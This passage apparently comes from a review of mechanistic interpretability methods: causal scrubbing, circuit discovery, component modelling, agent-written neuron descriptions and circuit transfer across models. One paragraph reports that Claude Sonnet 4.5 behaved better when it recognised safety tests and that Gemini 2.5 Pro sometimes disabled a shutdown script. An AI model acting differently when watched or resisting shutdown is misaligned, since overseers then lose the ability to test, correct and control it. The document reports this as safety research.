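The network has now answered a question about (5, 6, 7) without receiving the 5, the 6 or the 7. If the hypothesis is correct, it should do as well as before. The researcher repeats this with many reference inputs and calculates

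$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the model's loss when the researcher shuffles the right answers. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average.

Redwood swapped activations rather than setting them to zero or to the mean because its hypotheses are about the information that components carry. A component can carry no relevant information even if the network would break without it. For example, the claim that $m$ carries no relevant information in wiring C of the toy network would pass causal scrubbing.

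Redwood tested a hypothesis about how a small transformer checks whether brackets balance. Two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the complete version recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis allows more activations to be swapped between inputs, so it has more chances to fail. The complete version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

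Redwood also tested the usual account of induction heads, one of the best-known mechanisms in the field, in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In this account, an earlier head records the previous token and the induction head looks for a match. This account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. The score rose to 86% after Redwood complicated the account by letting the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding further paths for information, and treating three earlier heads as a special case.

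Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later gave three reasons in a comment on the original post: it is "moderately annoying to implement", it makes explanations look bad, and the field puts little effort into checking whether its explanations are faithful. Shlegeris thinks explanations usually look bad because they are bad. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. Someone pointed out in reply that other researchers had since used similar tests on small models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

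### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A high score does not establish a hypothesis, though a low score is evidence against it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings were known exactly. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scored 24 hypotheses that each proposed a different order. Causal scrubbing ranked these hypotheses sensibly. The correct one had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss rose as the proposed order got further from the real one.

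It could do so because each hypothesis specified the intermediate sums. If a researcher claims only that the program adds four digits, it passes the test whatever order it adds them in. The same problem arises with quicksort and mergesort, two algorithms that produce the same sorted list in different ways. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort can sort 3, 1 and 4, 2 separately and then merge the results, while quicksort can first separate the numbers below 3 from those above it. A network that used mergesort would pass the test for "this part sorts the list", and a researcher who had quicksort in mind might take that as confirmation.

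To rule out quicksort, the researcher would have to say which activation holds the numbers below 3. Likewise, someone still has to think of a claim specific enough to distinguish wirings A and B of the toy network. The claim that $m$ represents $x$ passes in both. The claim that $m$ represents $x$ and does not depend on $u$ passes in A but fails in B, because the test then takes $u$ from a random input.

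*Practical Pitfalls* also found hypotheses that passed despite predicting the wrong outputs. Suppose a network should compute exclusive or (XOR) on two bits but always returns the first bit, which is wrong half the time. A researcher proposes that it returns the second bit. The test keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the network now outputs a random bit, which is also wrong half the time. The false hypothesis therefore recovers all of the loss.

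This also happens when the network does better than chance. In another example, the program added several numbers and then wrongly added 2, so its average error was 2. The last number was always +1 or −1. The test checked the false hypothesis that this number did not matter by randomly replacing it with +1 or −1. The error fell to 0 in a quarter of cases, rose to 4 in another quarter, and stayed at 2 in the rest, so the average was still 2. Looking at the error on each input would have revealed these changes.

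Components that count against the right answer can cause a similar error in a language model. Suppose the known heads add 3 to the logit margin, an undiscovered head adds 1, and a suppressing head like 10.7 subtracts 1. The total is still 3, so a hypothesis that includes only the known heads appears complete. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add whichever details change the hypothesis's score most, which would expose an omission like this one.

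Some true hypotheses are hard to test. The method swaps activations only between inputs that match exactly on the proposed property, so it cannot use inputs with nearly the same value of a continuous quantity. If no other input in the dataset shares the property, there is nothing to swap. And if two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other.

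### What automated circuit discovery returns

Automated circuit discovery searches the connections between components, called edges, for a circuit. It needs only a task, a metric and usually a set of matched prompts, rather than the hypothesis that causal scrubbing starts from.

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one connection with its value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the connection permanently if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. It then tries the next one. This takes at least one run per connection, so later methods estimate all the effects together from a gradient. If $a$ is an activation in the intact run and $a'$ is its replacement, the estimated change in performance is

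$$\Delta P \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}.$$

The program ranks the connections by the size of this estimate and keeps the top ones. Arora and colleagues built a gradient-based pipeline like this to trace circuits through individual MLP neurons, where testing connections one at a time would be impractical.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line. In the earlier example where $y = 2um^2$, changing $m$ from 1 to −1 with $u = 1$ leaves the output at 2. The gradient at $m = 1$ is 4, so the formula predicts a change of −8. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 1 to −1 gives the correct change, 0, so Li and Subramani used a version that averages over several points.

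Even without this approximation, the search can miss redundant parts. If either A or B is enough for the task, ACDC can delete whichever it tries first and must then keep the other. The resulting circuit doesn't show that the model also had the deleted part.

Even a perfect search would show only which parts of a network matter, not what they do. In wiring C, a search with zero ablation would keep the connections from both $m$ and $u$ to the output, because the network fails without either, but it would not show that $u$ carries the answer and $m$ scales it. In the discussion of Redwood's post, Thomas Kwa called ACDC's output "sparse, unlabeled circuits" and asked whether they might be useful without labels.

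Language models can now supply the labels. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a model writes a short description of each unit based on the original prompt, excerpts of text where the unit was strongly active, and the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely. None of this evidence comes from an intervention, so the label is a hypothesis about the unit's role, and testing it still requires a targeted ablation.

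### Predicting the effect of many ablations

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablate random sets of components, rather than every pair or triple, and fit a statistical model that predicts the effect of ablating new sets. They call this component modelling.

For each input, their method ablates 5% or 10% of the components at random, records the network's margin for the right answer, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It then uses linear regression to fit

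$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 0 if component $i$ is ablated and 1 if it is intact. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much the component contributes. To test the fit, the researchers ablated new random sets and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual margins. They compared this with predictions that simply add up the effects of single ablations, or gradient estimates of those effects.

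| Image classifier | Components | Random ablations | Correlation, component model | Correlation, single ablations | Correlation, gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The 200,000 runs are far fewer than the ViT's 3.4 billion or so pairs of components, but they still take a lot of computation. The predictions also got worse when the researchers removed more components than in the data used for fitting. For ResNet-50, doubling the share removed from 5% to 10% lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48.

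The meaning of a weight depends on how many other components are missing. Suppose a researcher independently ablates each of two components, A and B, 10% of the time. In an OR arrangement, removing A makes a difference only when B is also missing, so A's weight is 0.1. In an AND arrangement, removing A makes a difference only when B is present, so A's weight is 0.9. If the researcher instead ablates each component 50% of the time, A's weight is 0.5 in both arrangements.

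A weight of 0.1 could therefore belong to one of two redundant components or to a component that always adds 0.1. Component modelling finds contributions that single ablations miss, but it does not show what produces them. Shah and colleagues used zero ablation, so the weights also include any harm from the replacement. They still found the weights useful for editing models, for example to fix particular errors or make a classifier forget one class of image.

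### Agents that describe and test neurons

The dominant framework for automatically describing neurons in language models comes from a 2023 OpenAI project by Bills and colleagues. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the method. GPT-4 read five text excerpts on which a neuron was most active and wrote a description of the neuron. In a second step, called simulation, GPT-4 used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

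Agents can now also run experiments. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes an agent that collects examples, forms a hypothesis, writes text that should or should not activate the feature, changes the activation to see how the output changes, and then revises its description. Each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70. If each neuron in GPT-2 XL cost the same, describing all of them would cost roughly $120,000 to $520,000.

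In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported results for agent-written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They used three tests:

- For detection, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
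- For simulation, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron's activations recovered 73% of the damage that the test could restore.
- For input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest test. Random text rarely mentions the subject of a description, so even a description that is much too broad can score well. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such tests, also calls detection easier than simulation, but notes that simulation can reward broad descriptions too. For example, if a neuron responds to "stop" only in some contexts, a description that mentions just the word can still produce a high correlation.

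Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more relevant to ablation because it measures how much of a neuron's effect on the model its description can replace. If the best possible prediction would lower the loss by 0.010, predictions from the descriptions lower it by about 0.007. The result applies only to strong activations, but these seem to account for most of the effect on the loss. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised MLP blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%.

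These results can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because the models, tools and definitions have all changed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable in the OpenAI project by its most generous measure, and estimates that roughly 90% now have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

The remaining work also depends on how many neurons matter at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if an agent can describe each neuron with little effort, researchers may still have far more descriptions to combine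 into an explanation of one answer.

Automated scores can also be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a common tool can cut excerpts so that a neuron's strongest activation always falls at the same position. A rule that predicted a peak there, without using the description, scored 0.466 on simulation. Writing new text from a description avoids this particular shortcut, which makes the input-synthesis result valuable.

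A more general check is to apply the whole procedure to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, which is also the purpose of a targeted ablation.

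A description may accurately predict when a neuron fires but leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found that an automated description of the neuron that promotes "John" did not mention "John", because it covered only the inputs that activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues address this by also tracing which components drive a neuron and which use its output. But their three headline tests mainly measure whether a description predicts activations, so the tests do not show that agents can choose between rival accounts of a neuron's role.

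### Usefulness or full mechanisms

If complete explanations take so much work, it may be better to judge interpretability by what it helps people do. Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They report being disappointed by progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks, and cite self-repair as one reason why interventions do not give clean information. They recommend choosing a concrete problem that matters for AI safety, measuring success on a test task, and trying the simplest methods first.

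Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without fully explaining how the model recognises a test. In another case, Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and changed the prompt to give shutdown priority. The model then always complied.

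The approach does not avoid the problems of ablation. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that, as with spoofing, it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing test recognition and not from a side effect of the intervention. They also do not reject mechanistic claims. A claim that predicts the result of a new intervention can serve as a test task, so the experiments on copy suppression would qualify in form, although the team holds work on models as small as GPT-2 to a higher standard.

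Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the search for full mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and a mechanistic explanation to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works may also help researchers predict when it will fail on future models.

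Gao argues that this work has measurable goals too, such as passing causal scrubbing without a loss of performance. Current methods score zero on the strictest measures, so there is plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits of about six neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification. The circuit for indirect object identification itself has 26 whole attention heads, or 1,664 channels. But the smaller circuits come from models trained to have few connections, so they do not show that ordinary models contain equally simple ones.

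A reply to Gao's post argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model, and that self-repair and suppressing heads make even approximate explanations unreliable. By contrast, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a test, only work that scores well will continue, even if nobody understands the model any better. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts gives examples of understanding that proved useful, including the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model.

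The two goals can also depend on each other. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by their usefulness. Neurons selected by an agent or a simple search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding and removal can lower a model's test score by the same amount, but someone could still recover hidden knowledge, so anyone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs to know which one caused the drop.

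## Do the findings and methods transfer to other settings?

Most of what researchers know about name-mover heads comes from one model, GPT-2 Small, and 15 sentence templates. To apply it to another model, they need to know whether that model also copies the right name with a few late attention heads, and whether an ablation would reveal those heads if they existed. If an ablation finds no name-movers, the model may not have any, or the ablation may have missed them.

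### What counts as the same mechanism

The claim that head 9.9 copies names can only be about GPT-2 Small, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Only a more general claim could hold in other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
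- Position: they are at a similar depth in the network.
- Development: they form at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads depend on an earlier head that records the previous token.
- Configuration: their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

In Trott's view, two components must at least share a function to count as the same. Function is also what ablation tests most directly, although path patching can provide evidence about relations between components.

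### Other wordings of the same task

The smallest change a researcher can make is to reword the prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts for a task, written from several templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. One of the tasks was subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The books on the table" with a plural verb. In GPT-2 Small, the agreement circuits fell into two groups that matched the templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

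They also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks and in a Pythia model. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can word the task in countless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to promote plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a much weaker effect of wording in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits for paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80 on the Jaccard index, compared with 0.56 for circuits found on random resamples of the same dataset.

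Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which partly cancels out the peculiarities of single prompts. Wu and colleagues report almost no overlap for the agreement task, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for that task, so their figures of 0.80 and 0.56 cover different sets of tasks.

The low figure for resampling shows that some differences between circuits come from the search itself. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, and with gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. A slightly different dataset can therefore push a connection above or below the cut-off, and so can a different estimation method. In one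 comparison on indirect object identification (IOI), two gradient methods produced circuits of only six and nine connections, which shared one connection (an overlap of 0.07).

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the prompt's wording, a researcher should check how much the circuit changes when only the data changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for prompts that ask a model to rate a text. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction shared 75% of their connections. Circuits found from two halves of the same dataset shared 65% to 70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than new data did.

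The model may treat two wordings of a question alike even if the circuits found for them really do differ in structure. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes questions where the circuit found on the original wording did not recover the model's performance, but circuits found on paraphrases did. A better test than comparing structure is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and see how well it works on another.

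### Circuits tested on other variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. The four tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads a list like "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name the object in a given box. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, which differed in complexity (such as two or three names), syntax (such as the order of the names) or domain (such as "Person X" instead of "Mary").

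For each variant, they ranked the model's connections on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything. Let $f_B(C_A)$ be the faithfulness of variant A's circuit on variant B's prompts. The shortfall when A's circuit replaces B's own is

$$f_B(C_B) - f_B(C_A).$$

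If B's circuit scores 0.90 on B and A's circuit scores 0.60 on B, the shortfall is 0.30. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than expected from random variation in the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs of variants in both directions.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
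| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The largest highlighted drop in faithfulness came from changing which object the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer got weaker as the positions got further apart.

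The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. When a pair transfers in only one direction, the reason may just be that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not vice versa. Two mechanisms that partly overlap can also produce one-way transfer, and the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

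The totals understate how often transfer succeeded. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Even a small shortfall counts as a failure if it exceeds the random variation. Some variants also change more than the wording. For example, the passive version of IOI replaces "John gave a drink to" with "John was given a drink by", which makes the missing name the giver instead of the recipient.

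Structural overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found similar divisions within addition in Gemma 2 2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by how many digits, from one to eight, each of the two numbers had. For each type, Sun measured how much patching each connection changed performance, then calculated the rank correlation between the results for every pair of types. A model is circuit-stable if these correlations are high on average.

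Linking problem types with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families. For example, problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second. A threshold of 0.4 gave only one family, which suggests that all the types share some components. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same.

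The differences between circuits coincided with differences in accuracy. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers, which should not matter in addition, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This suggests that the model has not learned one general procedure for addition, but it does not show that the circuit differences caused the errors.

### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

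A researcher who pools all the variants into one dataset may miss these differences. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing pairs of tasks. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing 5% of the model's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
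| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, yet the circuit from the mixture is faithful to both. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit was mostly a combination of the other two, so its high faithfulness did not show that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

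This happens because the search averages each connection's score over all the prompts. A connection that scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.5, which may easily put it in the top 5%. A connection that matters just as much, but on only 2% of the prompts, averages 0.02 and may be left out. Pooling the prompts can therefore merge common mechanisms and miss rare ones.

The mixed circuit kept only about 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it was about the same size and no less faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's connections were therefore unnecessary or replaceable.

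### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their version has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, record which connections account for 99% of the total effect.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
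4. Search for a circuit in each group with any existing method.

In GPT-2 Small, the procedure divided a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Most of the groups' circuits worked on one task and failed on the other. When the researchers divided the prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and its circuit was faithful to both.

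Within a task, grouping worked best where the variants differed most. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, at least 87% of the prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of these pairs, the circuits for the different groups clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the results were not consistently better than with random groups.

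Grouping also depends on some of the assumptions it is meant to test, so if the estimated effects are wrong, the groups may be wrong too. For mixtures within a task, the automatic method produced too many groups, and Rai and colleagues had to set the number to the known number of variants. Someone using a real dataset would not know that number, and would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common and how to assign new prompts. The researchers therefore treat the groups as hypotheses.

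### Training seeds and checkpoints

Two models with the same design and training data can differ because they start from different random weights. A number called the seed determines the starting weights. Trott examined Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token.

These heads formed at a similar time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Growth in the strongest head's attention to the previous token had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. However, any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will have a high correlation. The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds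 and layer 4 with others.

Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not ablate them, so the study is evidence about development and position but not about function. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did intervene. They studied subject-verb agreement in ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B, using prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, they ranked the neurons at the subject's position. They then found how many of the top neurons they needed to satisfy two conditions:

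- Mean-ablating the neurons removed at least half of the model's preference for the right verb.
- Patching in their values from the matching sentence with a singular or plural subject moved the preference at least halfway to its value on that sentence.

Every model learned the task within about the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Performance then stayed fairly stable, but the parts responsible for it changed. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number early in training, and a third head did so later. Ablating the early heads would have given very different results at different checkpoints, though there would have been no reason to expect this from the model's accuracy.

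The important neurons were more stable than the heads. In Pythia-1B, the required set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 had been in the earlier set. Eighteen of those 21 were still in the set at the end of training. The number of required neurons also tended to fall in the smaller models, though it rose substantially in two.

Yao and colleagues then reduced the final circuit in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one head, which carried most of the information about agreement. They had found the circuit with one type of sentence, but it also worked on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between the subject and verb, and examples from Wikipedia. This result suggests more transfer than the lack of overlap that Wu and colleagues found for the same task in GPT-2 Small. The two studies used different models and units of analysis, but Yao and colleagues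 tested whether one circuit works on other sentences, which measuring overlap cannot show.

### Other model sizes and families

The best evidence that findings transfer across model sizes comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They looked for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-movers, induction heads and other familiar types of head appeared across this range and formed after similar amounts of training. The algorithm for IOI also seemed to stay the same, even when different heads carried it out. But larger models had larger circuits, so finding a circuit of 26 heads in one model gives little idea of how many heads to expect in another.

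A component can also do the same thing in two models but have opposite ablation effects. In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads such as 10.7 make the model worse at IOI because they suppress its prediction of the right name. Tigges and colleagues found that such heads help the Pythia models, which already predict both names strongly by the time the heads act. In these models, the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

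Suppose a head in one model lowers the logit for "Mary" by 0.8 and the logit for "John" by 0.1. Removing it raises the margin of "Mary" over "John" by 0.7. If the corresponding head in another model lowers "Mary" by 0.1 and "John" by 0.8, removing it lowers the margin by 0.7. The description "suppresses copying" fits both heads, but "hurts performance on IOI" fits only the first. The importance of a type of head can also change between models. For example, function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks in larger models.

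Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They first scored the importance of every attention head and MLP block in the small model. If $s$ is this list of scores, the predicted scores for the larger model are

$$\hat{s} = sW,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that they learned by intervening on the larger model. They kept the components with high predicted scores close to their normal activations, moved the others towards their activations on a corrupted prompt, and adjusted $W$ until the model's output stayed close to normal.

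They judged each ranking by the area under its faithfulness curve as the circuit grows to include the whole model. The last step goes from half of the components to all of them, so even a ranking that recovers nothing before that step scores $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The table gives their best results on multiple-choice questions about colours. The last column subtracts the score of a random mapping from both the predicted and the direct score before taking their ratio.

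| Models | Random mapping | Predicted circuit | Direct search in the larger model | Predicted as a share of direct | Share after subtracting random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
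| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The 103% is less impressive than it looks, because direct search did badly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Qwen models, the predicted circuits were barely better than random ones. Still, some information did transfer between the two smaller Llama models. When the researchers trained $W$ on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for direct search. Shuffling the small model's scores removed most of the benefit. All the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, so it is unclear whether individual connections or neurons would transfer as well.

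### A neuron count that grows with the model

An accurate figure from one model can be misleading about others. The Goodfire researchers studied a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that it needs only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in its specialised MLP blocks if loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in other models, the number of neurons needed grew with model size in all four families of ordinary models, but at very different rates.

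| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed rose even though their share of the total fell, because the total grew 36-fold. The share measures how selectively a model uses its neurons, but the number matters more to someone who has to explain what each needed neuron does.

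Even the original 7.8% depends on which neurons a researcher counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLP blocks, but also has a shared block that processes every token. The Goodfire researchers left the shared block intact. With that block included, inneratom-ai found that their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

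Other findings also depend on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani's circuits were much more task-specific when made of neurons rather than heads and MLP blocks, so a result about one kind of unit may not hold for another.

### How well the methods work in other models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether the methods themselves transfer. Mueller and colleagues compared ways of finding circuits in four models on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and science questions. Their main score is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. These are some of the scores for IOI:

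| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patch every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Gradient estimates (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Patching every connection, which measures each effect exactly, was the best method on GPT-2 Small but did badly on Qwen, which is also a small model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer prompts to save time. The method also measures each connection's effect alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors without intervening on the model, were better than random in GPT-2 Small but worse than random in Llama. A researcher who had tested only GPT-2 Small would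 have had little warning of either failure.

EAP-IG transferred better, but it also did worse on harder tasks. In Llama, the same version scored 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.14 on the colour questions and 0.22 on the harder science questions. The benchmark could not test every combination of model and task, because a circuit for a task that a model cannot do would explain little. GPT-2 Small answered at most 9% of the questions correctly on any task except IOI.

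In a second part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for specific variables inside the models. A method that learns linear directions found the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. In the best layer of each model, swapping this variable between prompts had the predicted effect in at least 93% of cases. The same method mostly failed to find the "carry" in two-digit addition, where swaps had the predicted effect in 37% of cases in Gemma, no better than chance, and 66% in Llama. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a way that a linear method cannot find, and the benchmark alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

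The faithfulness score can also make a circuit look worse on prompts where the full model only slightly prefers the right answer. Suppose the full model's preference is 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.21. The score is the circuit's preference divided by the model's, or 21, although the two differ by only 0.20. On another prompt the model's preference is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.50, which gives a score of 0.63, much closer to 1, despite a larger difference of 0.30. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores on single prompts came from small denominators, so a comparison between prompts should report the difference as well as the ratio.

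### Prompts that line up token by token

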